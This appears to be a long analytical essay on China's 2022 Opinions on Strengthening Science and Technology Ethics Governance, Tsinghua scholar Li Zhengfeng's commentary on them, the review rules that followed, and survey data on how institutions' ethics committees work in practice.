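# Li Zhengfeng on China's 2022 Opinions on Strengthening Science and Technology Ethics Governance

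## The 2022 Opinions and where Li places it in China's governance system

The *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* are China's first national document devoted specifically to the ethics of science and technology. The General Office of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued them jointly in March 2022. They apply to all research and technology development, with particular attention to life science, medicine and artificial intelligence. Li Zhengfeng, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing who studies science policy, explained them to the public in an interview and discussed them again in an academic article two years later.

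The two offices define "science and technology ethics" as the values and rules of conduct that people must follow in research and technology development. Ethics governance puts those values and rules into practice through norms, committees, reviews, penalties and teaching. The offices said they acted because ethics governance lagged behind China's rapid innovation, with imperfect institutions, incomplete rules and uneven development across fields.

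The Opinions have six parts. Part I states the political line and five requirements for governance, including "ethics first" (considering ethics from the start of research) and "agile governance" (adjusting rules quickly as technology changes). Part II lists five ethical principles. Part III divides duties among government, institutions, scholarly societies and scientists, and Part IV covers standards, legislation and research on ethics. Part V, the longest, covers review, oversight, early warning and punishment. Part VI covers education and publicity.

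### A directive, not a statute

The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee make China's statutes. The State Council makes administrative regulations, which rank below statutes, and ministries make departmental rules, which rank below those regulations. Opinions from the two General Offices are outside this hierarchy. The central Party and state leadership uses them to tell officials what it wants them to do. The notice accompanying the 2022 Opinions required all regions and departments to implement them in light of their own conditions.

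The Opinions bind the bureaucracy first and reach laboratories through it. Part V lists penalties, such as stopping a project, recovering its funding or barring a scientist from government-funded work for a time, but leaves ministries, funders and employers to impose them "in accordance with law". The drafters did not regard their text as sufficient, since Part IV calls for turning important ethics norms into laws and regulations, and for research on such legislation in life science, medicine and AI during the 2021–2025 five-year plan. A few months after the release, the legal scholars Zhao and Xie (2022) judged in *The Ethical Dimension of Science-Technology Governance and Its Legalization* that the governance framework was far from mature and that the relation between ethics and law still needed clarifying.

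The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, which guides and coordinates the whole effort, existed before the Opinions. In March 2023 a reform plan of the Party and the State Council made it an academic, expert committee under a new Central Science and Technology Commission. The statutory basis for ethics governance is the Science and Technology Progress Law. Wang, Wen and Li (2024), in *中国式现代化视域下科技伦理治理的问题意识* (an article on ethics governance and "Chinese-style modernisation"), recount that a December 2021 revision added a provision on improving the ethics governance system to that law. The Opinions followed three months later, and Wang and colleagues call them the field's 总纲领, its general programme. Departmental rules later set out procedures, with the 2023 Review Measures covering research in general and the 2026 AI Measures covering artificial intelligence.

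### From the gene-edited babies to the final text

Accounts of this history usually start in November 2018, when He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited human embryos with the gene-cutting tool CRISPR and that twin girls had been born from them. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment, and in December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

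Provincial investigators found that He Jiankui had forged his ethics approval. Measures in force since December 2016 already required a committee to review biomedical research on people. The case therefore shows a gap in enforcement, since no one checked that a real committee had approved the project.

The Opinions do not name the case, but Chinese scholars connect the two. Chen and Xie (2022) write in *Technological ethical governance needs practical wisdom* that incidents involving gene editing and AI pushed ethics governance from the background to the foreground. Wang and colleagues add that regulators and scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, while the public was divided, with some people judging it by its consequences and others by duty, contract or virtue.

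On 24 July 2019 the Party's top reform commission met under Xi Jinping and approved the plan for a national ethics commission. Pan and Yang (2023), in *以科学共同体实践机制推进科技伦理治理*, report that the meeting described science and technology ethics as values that scientific activity must observe. In January 2021 the new Civil Code took effect, with clauses on trials of new drugs and treatments and on research involving human genes and embryos. Wang, in a paper on biotechnology ethics, *试论我国生物科技伦理治理现代化的问题和策略*, lists these clauses among the steps towards the present system. On 28 July 2021 the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology released a draft for public comment, *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2021). The reform commission passed the text that December, and the final version appeared on 20 March 2022, three years and four months after He Jiankui's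 announcement.

### Did the document lose rank on the way?

The draft was titled "Guiding Opinions" and the final text just "Opinions". In a note to its English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes this change as a downgrade in authority by the issuers. Ji (2022), a philosopher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, appears to take the opposite view in *On the Innovation of the Governance over Ethics in Science and Technology*. Ji puts a rise in the level of governance first among four innovations that the document asks for.

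One judgement concerns a word in the title, and the other concerns the level at which China governs the subject. Ji's is the better guide to whether the document gained or lost weight, because the rank of the issuer matters a great deal in China. One department of one ministry put out the draft, while the final text carries the authority of the central offices of both Party and government. The word "guiding" matters less. The 2012 regulations on Party and government paperwork recognise fifteen types of official document, including "opinions", but "guiding opinions" is not a separate, higher type. According to Wang, the text was still called "Guiding Opinions" when the reform commission passed it, so the title changed between that meeting and publication. The final text does not explain the change.

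A comparison of the two versions gives a mixed picture. Some duties became stricter:

- The ministry's draft required committee approval for work that posed high ethical risks to humans or laboratory animals. The final text requires it for any work involving them.
- The draft proposed to study a list of high-risk activities and to "explore" a public register. The final text gives the list to the national commission and makes registration of such activities compulsory.
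- A new governance requirement, compliance with laws and regulations, joined the original four.

Other provisions became milder. The draft allowed permanent bans on offenders, while the final text mentions only exclusion from government-funded work "for a certain period". Ethics teaching went from a "compulsory" part of relevant degrees to an "important" one. The final text also no longer describes the national commission as the "highest" advisory, review and regulatory body, which fits its later conversion into an expert committee. These changes don't amount to a general retreat, because the drafters also broadened the document's coverage.

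### Li's post and his writings on the subject

Li is a professor in Tsinghua's School of Social Sciences and deputy director of the university's Center for Science and Technology Development and Governance. He works on ethics governance and science policy. His fullest public comment on the Opinions is the China News Service interview *Without ethics, will technology backfire on humanity?*. Tsinghua's English version is undated. The interviewer treats the Opinions as already issued, so the interview took place after 20 March 2022. The most likely year is 2022, because Li mentions none of the 2023 rules.

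His academic work on ethics governance began earlier and runs on past the interview:

- Li (2021), in *Constructing the Trust Relationship of Sci-Technology Ethics Governance Community*, argued before the Opinions existed that many parties must take part in ethics governance and that trust among them is the precondition.
- In March 2022, the month of the Opinions, he published an article with Li Qiufu and Zhang Hui on a new view of development for ethics governance.
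- In 2023 he and Wang Shuo proposed a model for teaching the subject.
- Two articles followed in 2024, the one with Wang and Wen and Li and Liu (2024), in *科技伦理治理要准确把握新科技革命及其伦理问题的新特点*, on the new features of ethical problems in emerging technology.

*Science & Technology Review* published a group of papers on ethics governance in September 2022. Scholars other than Li wrote the first three. The journal later published Li's article with Wang and Wen.

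Li and Liu never name the Opinions, so their article shows how Li thinks about the problem but not what he thinks of the document. In their article, Li, Wang and Wen criticise the official definition of science and technology ethics in the Opinions. They call it narrow, close to research ethics and professional conduct, and say that today's debate concerns the social ethics of a whole technological age. Ji instead reads the document as a move beyond professional ethics, towards the problems that new products cause in use. The opening definition supports the narrower reading because it is about how people carry out research and development, while one of the principles in Part II supports Ji's because it extends to the misuse of results and the risks of applying them.

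### The latecomer argument

Li begins his case for the document with a change in what scientists study. He told China News Service that they mostly studied mechanical motion or the inorganic world in the past, but that life science and information technology involve far more research on human beings. As a result, ethical questions that used to be scattered now arise at almost every step.

In 2016 China set itself the goal of becoming a world power in science and technology. Britain became one in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and Germany in the nineteenth, when, according to Li, science raised fewer ethical questions. China is pursuing its goal at a time when science raises more of them, and he concludes that it must be responsible about ethics if it is to become a power at all. It also started late and has less time to build a governance system than European countries and America,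 which had decades to develop and correct theirs. To get a working system quickly, China has to intensify its measures, repair particular weaknesses and form a "holistic governance layout". In Li's view, the Opinions provide that layout and begin a new phase of comprehensive governance.

The first premise is broadly true, but it oversimplifies the history. Germany itself is a counterexample. In the 1890s the physician Albert Neisser injected patients, many of them prostitutes, with serum from people who had syphilis, without asking their consent. The scandal led the Prussian government to issue a directive on consent in 1900. Physicists who worked on the atomic bomb also faced ethical questions, though they studied inorganic matter. Li does qualify the premise with "relatively speaking", and the version he later wrote with Liu is more careful. Li and Liu describe three shifts: machines now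 replace mental as well as physical work, people apply their control of nature to their own bodies, and digital technology is rebuilding the foundations of society. They argue that, as one consequence, ethical problems now arise before there is a finished product, during basic research on gene editing or the design of a language model. This is a better argument for reviewing projects at the start than the contrast between living and dead matter.

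Other Chinese scholars also think lateness matters. Wang and Xu (2022), in *Ethical governance*, trace China's frequent ethical problems partly to the disadvantages of learning and catching up, alongside the professionalisation of science and differences between Chinese and Western ethical culture. They see the rush to catch up as contributing to misconduct, while Li uses lateness mainly to explain why the remedy must be fast and comprehensive. If Wang and Xu are right, the hurry that makes an ethics system urgent may also make institutions reluctant to let it slow them down, a possibility Li leaves out.

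The weakest step in Li's argument is from China's "late" start to the need for "overall design". A country that starts late could also borrow tested rules field by field, and Wang and colleagues, Li among them, recommend learning from developed countries' norms, laws and review practices. The case for a central plan is stronger if the problem is gaps between fields and agencies, with medicine under one set of rules and AI under almost none. The Opinions describe development as uneven, which supports that reading. He Jiankui's forged ethics approval suggests a simpler need for inspection. Ge and An (2022) agree with Li about the "new phase". Their *Review and prospect of the construction of governance system* also treats the national commission and the Opinions together as the start of a new chapter.

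### How "bottom-up" were Europe and America?

Li contrasts China's path with that of Europe and America, which he describes to China News Service as a mature system built "from the bottom up". Scientists there were the first to reach the frontier of research and face its risks, and they set up ethics committees from the 1960s. He does not rank the two models, saying that the best mechanism for one country may not be the best for another because traditions, institutions and social tolerance differ.

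American history only partly fits this account. Some hospitals and research centres set up review committees on their own initiative. But in 1966 the US Public Health Service made committee review a condition of its research grants, and in 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which required institutions applying for federal health research money to have a board to review studies on human subjects. Congress acted after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left several hundred Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. The central mandate followed a scandal, much as it did in China after 2018. Europe doesn't look especially bottom-up today either. Wang and colleagues themselves describe the European Union's AI Act of 2024 as the first comprehensive law on AI regulation and a model worth studying.

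The two systems therefore differ more in scope than in the direction of authority. In both countries, the central government sets the obligation and committees inside universities and hospitals make the judgements. The 1974 Act covered biomedical and behavioural research on people and worked through federal grants. The Opinions cover every field of science and technology and apply to companies as well as universities, regardless of who funds the work.

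## The ethical principles and how far they can guide decisions

The Opinions cover every field, so the same principles must apply to both a gene-editing laboratory and a company training a language model. The General Offices of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council list five principles in Part II. The ten bodies that issued the 2023 Review Measures repeated these five and added criteria for judging a project. They did not sort the criteria by principle, so the way the table's last column matches criteria to principles is an interpretation.

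| Principle | What the Opinions ask of a project | Related criteria in the 2023 Review Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Advance human wellbeing | Benefit the economy, society, people's livelihoods and the environment | The project has scientific and social value |
| Respect the right to life | Avoid harm to body and mind; respect dignity and privacy; let participants know and choose; reduce, replace and refine the use of laboratory animals | Consent forms are complete and clear; arrangements for treating or compensating injured participants are reasonable; animal care meets welfare standards |
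| Fairness and justice | Respect religious and cultural differences; treat social groups fairly; prevent discrimination | Recruitment is fair; vulnerable people get special protection; algorithms are fair |
| Control risk reasonably | Assess uncertainty objectively; guard against misuse; protect public, biological and ecological security | The balance of risk and benefit is reasonable; control and emergency plans are workable |
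| Openness and transparency | Encourage reasonable public participation; disclose work that raises major ethical issues; report truthfully | Algorithms and models are transparent; the plan for declaring and managing conflicts of interest is reasonable |

The name "right to life" is misleading, because the principle also covers privacy, consent and the treatment of animals. Turning the principles into procedure weakened openness the most, since none of the 2023 criteria requires a project to involve the public. The criteria are also somewhat circular, because the first is that a project should comply with the principles.

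Neither the 2022 Opinions nor the 2023 Review Measures ranks the principles. The wording also leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Projects should avoid harm "to the greatest extent possible", control risks "rationally" and encourage "reasonable" participation. If two principles conflict, a committee has to settle the matter by vote, and two-thirds of the members present must agree to a decision.

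### Principles for projects, requirements for officials

Part I of the Opinions contains a separate list of five governance requirements:

- Ethics first: prevent problems at their source and build ethics into the whole research process.
- Compliance with laws and regulations: carry out ethics work within the law and speed up the creation of a legal system for it.
- Agile governance: track risks, give early warning, and adjust methods and norms in good time.
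- Fit with national conditions: suit the system to China's stage of scientific development, its society and its culture.
- Open cooperation: work with other countries, build consensus and contribute "Chinese wisdom" to global governance.

Each principle is worded as a standard for "S&T activities", so a committee can check a project against it. The requirements apply to the people who run the system. A committee could reject a drug trial whose consent form hides a known side effect, because that violates the participants' right to know, but it could hardly reject one for a lack of agile governance. An official who leaves a rule unchanged for ten years while the technology changes fails the agility requirement, even if every project in the district is harmless.

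"Ethics first" applies to both officials and researchers, because officials can't prevent harm at its source unless researchers think about it when they design their work. The requirements can also conflict. Turning an ethical norm into law makes it easier to enforce but slower to change, so legislation can make governance less agile.

### Li on steering science and on "soft constraints"

Li explains the general purpose of ethics governance, but does not discuss the five principles one by one in the interview or in his two 2024 articles. He told China News Service that ethics governance is "by no means meant to hinder" science, but steers it in a legitimate direction and broadens its path. This purpose is reasonable and matches the Opinions' aim of combining innovation with risk prevention. Committees will still hinder some projects, which Li accepts elsewhere in the interview when he describes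 how they restrain research with excessive ethical risks.

He also argued that ethical norms have developed to match administrative controls and legal constraints, and are "no longer entirely soft constraints". The word "entirely" matters because some principles have much more force behind them than others. Part V of the Opinions expressly forbids work that endangers public, biological or ecological security, harms people's lives, health or dignity, or infringes participants' right to know and choose. Those bans cover most of the principles on risk and the right to life. Part V has no equivalent ban on discrimination, secrecy or research that benefits nobody, although officials could still punish some of these as general ethics violations.

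The 2023 Review Measures are stricter about procedure than about substance. The offences they list for researchers include forging an approval, starting work without one, going beyond its scope and obstructing a review, followed by a catch-all clause. A scientist who skips ethics review is therefore more clearly liable to penalties than one whose approved project turns out to treat some group unfairly.

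### Facial recognition: security against privacy

Li's one concrete example in discussing China's system is facial recognition. He asks how people can use it without compromising the public's privacy, and offers the question as a case for shared responsibility. He does not name the principles involved or say which should take priority. A city that installs cameras in its stations to find wanted criminals can appeal to the wellbeing principle, which includes people's sense of security, and to the risk principle, which includes public security. Respect for privacy, part of the right-to-life principle, counts against the same cameras. The Opinions include all of these considerations but give no way of weighing them against each other.

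Li thinks that growing public awareness provides a realistic basis for consensus. The survey evidence he later published with Wang and colleagues is less encouraging. They cite a 2021 survey by the think tank 人民智库 in which 81.52% of Chinese respondents accepted "Skynet", a surveillance network that uses facial recognition. Yet facial recognition was one of the two technologies the public viewed most negatively. In December 2023 Tsinghua researchers ran an online survey with 3,000 valid responses and found that acceptance varied widely by use. Some respondents put privacy first, some public safety, and others the freedom to enjoy entertainment. The sample was not random, so the exact percentages may not hold nationally, but the division is plausible. People seem to judge particular uses of facial recognition, so there may be no general consensus on the technology as a whole.

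Zhang and Xiao (2022), in *Ethical principles in the fields of science and technology*, use bioethics as an example to argue that the five principles can themselves help to coordinate the competing claims in such conflicts. Ma (2026), in *Research on Adaptive Mechanisms of Ethical Review of Science and Technology*, is more sceptical, arguing that review by principle tends to shrink into a checklist and that committees may then balance conflicting principles mechanically.

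Ma's alternative is "reflective equilibrium", a method from the philosopher John Rawls. A reviewer moves back and forth between general principles and judgements about particular cases, revising either until they fit together. Norman Daniels later added background theories, including scientific knowledge. For facial recognition, a committee would start with its existing idea of privacy, study how the cameras work, and then perhaps revise its view of how much privacy people can reasonably expect.

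This describes careful judgement better than a checklist does, but Ma does not explain how far a committee may go in redefining privacy. Ma also treats privacy as a hard constraint that social benefits cannot override, and that constraint is weaker than it appears if a committee may redefine privacy when cameras are convenient.

### Six features of the new ethical problems

Facial recognition is a fairly mature technology. Li and Liu argue in their 2024 article that emerging technologies raise ethical problems of a new kind, with six features:

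1. They arise earlier, before there is a finished product.
2. They spread wider. Digital products cross old industry boundaries and carry problems such as opaque algorithms and data discrimination with them.
3. They disrupt more deeply. Human enhancement could change the biological basis on which people have built their ideas of rights and morality.
4. They are more uncertain. People cannot predict the form, scope or outcome of the problems, and existing ethical frameworks may not contain them.
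5. They need more expertise. Risks differ greatly from one complex technology to another.
6. They depend more on context. The same technology can raise different problems in different cultures and uses, which makes "compliance" harder to define.

The article is a short opinion piece that gives examples of these features but does not measure them. Li and Liu's example of resistance in Muslim countries to reproduction outside the body is too broad, because married couples in Egypt and Iran use IVF, and religious disputes there have centred on donors and surrogacy. The example still supports their point about context, perhaps better than they intended, because the disagreement is about particular uses of the technique.

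Expertise is the feature that bears most directly on the Opinions. In discussing it, Li and Liu write that insufficient information and bounded rationality (the limits on what people can work out) make accurate, uniform ethical principles hard to achieve. Yet the Opinions set uniform principles for all of science and technology. Li and Liu's claim is also in some tension with their own remedies, which include interdisciplinary review groups to help develop universal principles.

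The two positions are compatible if the emphasis is on "accurate" and "uniform" together. It is hard to write a principle that applies to every field and also gives precise instructions. People in every field can accept "control risk reasonably" because it does not specify what is reasonable. The Opinions set uniform principles and, in Part IV, leave the detail to separate norms for life science, medicine and AI.

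The 2026 AI Measures follow this design. They keep the five principles and add two for AI: protect privacy and security, and ensure that systems are controllable and trustworthy. Reviewers must check, for example, whether users can control a system and intervene in its basic operation, a question that does not apply to experiments on mice. Li and Liu's doubt is thus a good reason not to expect five general principles to decide cases, but a weaker reason to do without them.

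### Does agile governance resolve the tension?

Agile governance only partly addresses the difficulty of applying the principles. Li and Liu recommend it, paired with prevention, as a response to deep disruption and uncertainty, and recommend stronger ethics review for problems of expertise and context. That division is sensible. Updating a rule helps when the technology changes or someone discovers a new risk, but it does little when the same facial recognition system needs different treatment in a hospital and a shopping centre at the same time. The committee then needs to understand each setting, however recent its rules are. Faster updates also don't settle how much privacy to give up for security.

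Chinese officials have also been slower than the word "agile" suggests. The *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which the science ministry published in September 2021, called for agile governance and already included the two principles added for AI in 2026. Those principles took about four and a half years to reach the review rules for AI.

The list of AI research that needs a second check by outside experts has changed even less. The ministries promised in 2023 to adjust the list as necessary, but its three AI categories were the same in 2026: certain systems that merge humans and machines, algorithms able to mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems in risky settings. These categories are broad enough to cover many newer products, so the ministries haven't necessarily neglected the list. But committees have had to do most of the adapting, by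 deciding which new systems fit the old descriptions.

### Agreement on principles, few ways to measure them

The government has presented the five principles as common ground. In Xinhua's *Sci-tech ethics guideline to effectively prevent risks* (2022), Xiangli Bin, then a vice-minister of science and technology, claimed that they "fully absorbed international rules and consensus" while reflecting China's stage of development and culture. He said that experts in science, ethics and law drew them up after extensive research, and that many scientists gave their opinions.

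Xiangli was describing his own ministry's work and did not specify which international rules he meant, but his claim is mostly correct. The Opinions have a counterpart for each of the four principles bioethicists commonly use: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The main difference is that autonomy has no heading of its own and appears under the right to life, as a right to know and choose. A reader from another tradition might give autonomy more prominence. The wellbeing principle is also broader than "doing good" in medicine because it counts economic development among the benefits.

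Agreement on general principles gives only limited guidance in specific cases. Ma points to the Moral Machine experiment, in which MIT researchers asked people in 233 countries and territories whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident, and collected 40 million decisions. Participants broadly agreed on protecting life, but their choices in particular scenarios differed markedly between cultures.

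Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made a related criticism in November 2026 at the first annual conference of the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics. Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026) reports that she welcomed the society's creation as an important step. At the conference, according to *Science and Technology Daily*'s *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (2026), she argued that the field lacks action, not consensus. She said that technology changes faster than the rules, and that ethical positions are hard to apply because they offer principles but no concrete standards of measurement. She wanted markets, society and citizens to share the work of governance, with the government controlling the key matters that must be off limits.

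Jiang was talking about ethics in general, not only the Opinions, but the 2026 AI Measures illustrate her point. Reviewers must ask whether the criteria for selecting training data are "reasonable" and whether the protection of private data is "sufficient". These questions are much more specific than "persist in fairness and justice", and a committee can use them to decide what to examine, but they don't define what result would be good enough. Two competent committees could examine the same hiring system, find the same gap in error rates between men and women, and disagree about whether to approve it.

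One exception is the 2023 Review Measures' definition of "minimal risk" as the risk of ordinary daily life or of a routine health check. A committee can use that comparison to decide whether a project qualifies for a simpler review. Standards bodies could write similar benchmarks for an AI system's error rates or its resistance to attack. The industry ministry began looking for practical approaches in May 2026, when it launched the regional trials described in Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

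In *The Identity Dilemma in S&T Ethics Research*, Li's co-author Wang Shuo argues that purely normative work has struggled to guide governance, and calls for surveys, case studies, data analysis and simulated experiments. In Li's facial recognition example, such research could establish how often a camera misidentifies people, whether the errors affect one group more than others, and which uses the public accepts. A committee with those findings could apply the fairness principle more consistently, but it would still have to decide how much loss of privacy to accept for a safer station.

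## How duties are divided among government, institutions and scientists

The Opinions, issued by the General Offices of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council, place "main responsibility" (主体责任), the primary duty to manage ethics, on universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies. In a case like the station cameras, the institution developing the system therefore has to make the first judgement. Government bodies supervise these institutions, and individual scientists have duties of their own. Parts III and V of the Opinions set out this division, which Li does not go through in the interview.

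### From the national commission to the laboratory

| Who | Main duties in the Opinions | Answers to | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Ethics Commission | Guide and coordinate the national system; draw up a list of high-risk activities | No body named | No penalty named |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Run the commission's secretariat | The commission, in that role | No penalty named |
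| Sector ministries and local governments | Write detailed rules; supervise committees and high-risk work; organise expert re-review; investigate major cases | The commission, through regular reports | No penalty named |
| Universities, institutes, hospitals and companies | Manage ethics daily; set up a committee where required and let it work independently; investigate violations | The department above them | That department investigates the institution and its head |
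| Scientific societies | Mobilise scientists; promote self-discipline; inform the public | No body named | No penalty named |
| Scientists and project leaders | Learn the rules; stay within the approved scope; report violations | Their institution, funder and sector ministry | Sanctions ranging from an order to correct the work to criminal prosecution |

The penalties fall mostly on those at the bottom of the system. A scientist can lose a professional qualification, but the Opinions specify no consequence for a province that doesn't submit its report. Public servants responsible for an ethics violation do face disciplinary action, and general rules on neglect of duty still apply. But the main pressure on a ministry is its duty to report to the national commission and accept the commission's supervision.

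That pressure has probably weakened since 2022, because the commission is now an advisory body and poorly placed to discipline the ministries it advises. In February 2023 it still reviewed and passed the measures on medical research that the National Health Commission and three other departments (2023) issued as *涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法*. A month later the reform plan turned it into an expert committee. Under the 2023 Review Measures, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), the science ministry leads supervision and should "listen to" the commission's advice on important matters. The ministry also publishes the list of projects that need expert re-review.

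Local governments have had to set up their own part of the system. Shenzhen, where He Jiankui had worked, adopted its plan, *深圳市关于加强科技伦理治理的实施方案* (Shenzhen municipal government, 2024), six years after his announcement. The plan set up a coordinating body with an office in the city's science and innovation bureau. The national commission and a provincial counterpart guide and supervise this body.

### Which institutions must have a committee?

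CSET's English translation of the Opinions is misleading about which institutions must set up an ethics committee. It includes institutions that work in fields such as life science, medicine and AI, "or" whose research involves ethically sensitive areas. The Chinese text has no "or". It requires a committee only if an institution works in one of those fields and also meets a second condition, 研究内容涉及科技伦理敏感领域的, meaning "where the research content involves an ethically sensitive area".

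The 2023 Review Measures support this reading. Their Chinese text repeats the sentence and adds that other institutions that need ethics review "may" set up a committee. CSET's translation of the repeated sentence uses "and".

The English version would require a firm that writes route-planning software for warehouses to have a committee, because the firm works in AI, but the Chinese version probably would not. Neither document defines "sensitive", which leaves firms considerable room to decide what counts. The commentary in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) overstates the duty when it describes committees as compulsory for every organisation developing AI. The article's own translation of the 2026 AI Measures refers back to the 2023 rule, including both of its conditions.

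An institution that is not required to form an ethics committee must still get a committee's approval for work involving people or laboratory animals. If it has no committee of its own, the approval must come from another institution's committee.

### A hospital and a foreign partner

If a city hospital in China and a university abroad want to train a model that detects lung cancer from patients' scans and medical records, the project needs review even though it involves no experiments on patients. The 2023 Review Measures cover research that uses personal data, and the medical rules of the same year expressly include health records.

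The project leader assesses the risks and applies to the hospital's ethics committee. The application describes the research plan, the source of the records, the consent forms, the funding and the partner's qualifications. The committee must have at least seven members, including experts in the relevant science, in ethics and in law, and people from outside the hospital. The 2026 AI Measures also require expertise in AI. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), at an army medical university's hospital in Chongqing, had already recommended in *医学人工智能研究伦理审查实施路径探析* that software engineers and computer scientists take part in reviewing medical AI. Without them, a committee might miss technical faults, such as a model that fails on images from older scanners.

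Consent is likely to be a difficult issue because the hospital collected the records to treat people. Wang and colleagues cite the Royal Free hospital in London, which gave the AI company DeepMind data on 1.6 million patients without adequately protecting their privacy or obtaining informed consent. A Chinese committee would have to ask whether the patients agreed to this use and whether the partner needs records that identify them. The committee normally has 30 days to decide. If it refuses, the researchers can appeal only to the same committee.

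A hospital without a suitable committee must commission another committee in writing. Zhou, Sun and Zhou (2024) point out in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* that the 2023 Review Measures also let researchers who belong to no institution use commissioned review. For AI projects, the 2026 rules add outside service centres, but the same centre may not both review and re-review a project.

The next step depends on what the model does. If it marks suspicious spots for a radiologist to examine, it probably isn't on the high-risk list. If it decides alone which patients get a biopsy, it probably is, because the list includes highly autonomous decision systems in situations that carry health risks. The hospital would then need expert re-review:

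1. The hospital's committee gives preliminary approval.
2. The hospital applies to the provincial authority, or to the relevant ministry if it belongs directly to a central body.
3. That authority convenes at least five experts, none of them from the hospital's committee, and replies within 30 days. Two-thirds of the panel must agree on its opinion.
4. The committee makes the final decision on the basis of the panel's opinion.
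5. The hospital registers the project on a national platform within 30 days of approval.

Registration therefore gives the government a record of the project but is not a further permission.

The Opinions require joint projects with foreign partners to meet the ethics rules of both countries and pass review in both, so in practice they have to satisfy the stricter country's requirements. For example, American rules often exempt research on records that no longer identify anyone, but a Chinese committee could still reject the project.

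Once a project begins, the committee must check on it at least once a year, or every six months if it is on the high-risk list. The project leader must report any change that may alter the risks, such as a plan to sell the model to insurers. The committee can then order a new review or suspend the work.

If the project leader sends the partner more records than the committee approved, the hospital investigates first. In CSET's English translation, institutions must hold violators strictly accountable, but the Chinese text requires this only in serious cases (情节严重), which gives the hospital more discretion over minor ones. The hospital, the funder or the ministry can stop the work, recover the money, and revoke the leader's awards or professional qualifications. A Party member also faces Party discipline, and a suspected crime goes to the criminal authorities.

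If a hospital's director is under suspicion, the department above the hospital takes over the case. Many private companies have no such department, so the 2023 Review Measures assign their cases to the provincial science authority. For AI, penalties come from existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, according to Geopolitechs' translation of the 2026 rules. The largest fine for misusing patients' records would come from the personal information law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover for serious violations.

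### Li on shared responsibility and committees

Li comments on the division of duties only in general terms. He told China News Service that ethics governance needs "a sense of shared responsibility", using facial recognition as his example, but he did not discuss main responsibility, the ministries or the penalties. He, Wang and Wen give a fuller reason for sharing the duty in their 2024 article. They argue that ethical problems arise from research to everyday use, so any member of society may cause them or help to govern them.

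The same article leaves open how to define the limits of the duties of government, scientists, companies and the public. Part III of the Opinions had divided duties among most of these groups two years earlier. The open question implies that Li and his co-authors found this division incomplete, though they do not present the question as a criticism.

The duties in the Opinions fall on those who do research and development, which leaves out some users of the technology. A shop that buys a finished facial recognition system and uses it on customers does neither, so it probably needs no ethics committee's approval, although data law still applies. Li's shared responsibility would include the shop, but people who share a duty can each leave it to someone else. The Opinions reduce that risk by naming one institution that must act first. The two ideas are compatible as long as the shared duty adds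 to the institution's duty and does not replace it.

Li is more specific about ethics committees, though he is describing European and American ones. He says they assess a project's ethical risks, and the research is "duly restrained" if the researchers have not fully considered the possible ethical problems or if the committee refuses approval because the risks are excessive. The Opinions give Chinese committees a similar role. The Chinese wording is 把好科技伦理关, roughly "guard the ethical gate", which CSET translated as grasping "the relationship between S&T and ethics".

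Li does not discuss what happens when ethics reviewers work for the institution seeking approval. His article with Wang and Wen comes closer to the problem. It describes ethics committees as "boundary organisations", bodies that work between science and the rest of society, and discusses how to arrange their structure, duties and procedures.

### What 313 institutions reported

An institution benefits from approving its own projects, which bring in grants, publications or sales, and its ethics committee depends on it for staff, offices and budget. The institution is also the first to investigate violations, so it may have to expose its own committee's mistake.

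The best evidence on how institutions handle this role comes from a survey by Xia, Wang and Ge (2026), reported in *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设*. The survey covered institutions that had held national research projects in biomedicine and population health since the 2016–2020 five-year plan. One person responsible for ethics answered for each institution between May and July 2024. Removing duplicates and institutions outside the relevant fields left 313 of the 386 replies.

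| Reported by the institution | Universities (99) | Research institutes (72) | Medical institutions (53) | Companies (89) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has ethics rules | 94.9% | 86.1% | 100% | 52.8% |
| Has an ethics committee | 86.9% | 77.8% | 100% | 19.1% |
| Committees with fewer than seven members | 11.6% | 16.1% | 0% | 76.5% |
| Has exchanged with scientific societies on ethics | 21.2% | 11.1% | 47.2% | 1.1% |

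Of the 89 companies, 17 had a committee, and only four of those committees met the legal minimum of seven members. Companies' ethics rules, where they existed, were mostly operating procedures for work on people or laboratory animals, with little on committees, risk assessment or emergencies. More than 30% of companies had never given ethics training.

Yet all but five of the companies said they actively assess ethical risks. Some may do this competently without a committee. But the gap is also a reason for caution, because respondents were describing their own work, and it is easier to claim that a company assesses risks than that it has a seven-member committee.

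The survey does not prove that 72 companies were breaking the rules. Some may not have worked in sensitive areas, and others could have used a partner hospital's committee, which is common for drug trials. The 2023 Review Measures had also been in force for only five to eight months. But these companies had all taken part in state-funded biomedical projects, so they were probably better prepared than the average Chinese company. The figures provide little evidence about software firms.

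Medical institutions did best, perhaps because they have had review duties for longer. But having a committee doesn't guarantee good decisions. During site visits, some institutions told Xia and colleagues about a shortage of qualified reviewers, inconsistent standards, opaque procedures and gaps in monitoring approved projects. The survey did not test whether committees favour their own institutions, which would require comparing their decisions with those of outside reviewers.

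### Is review often a formality?

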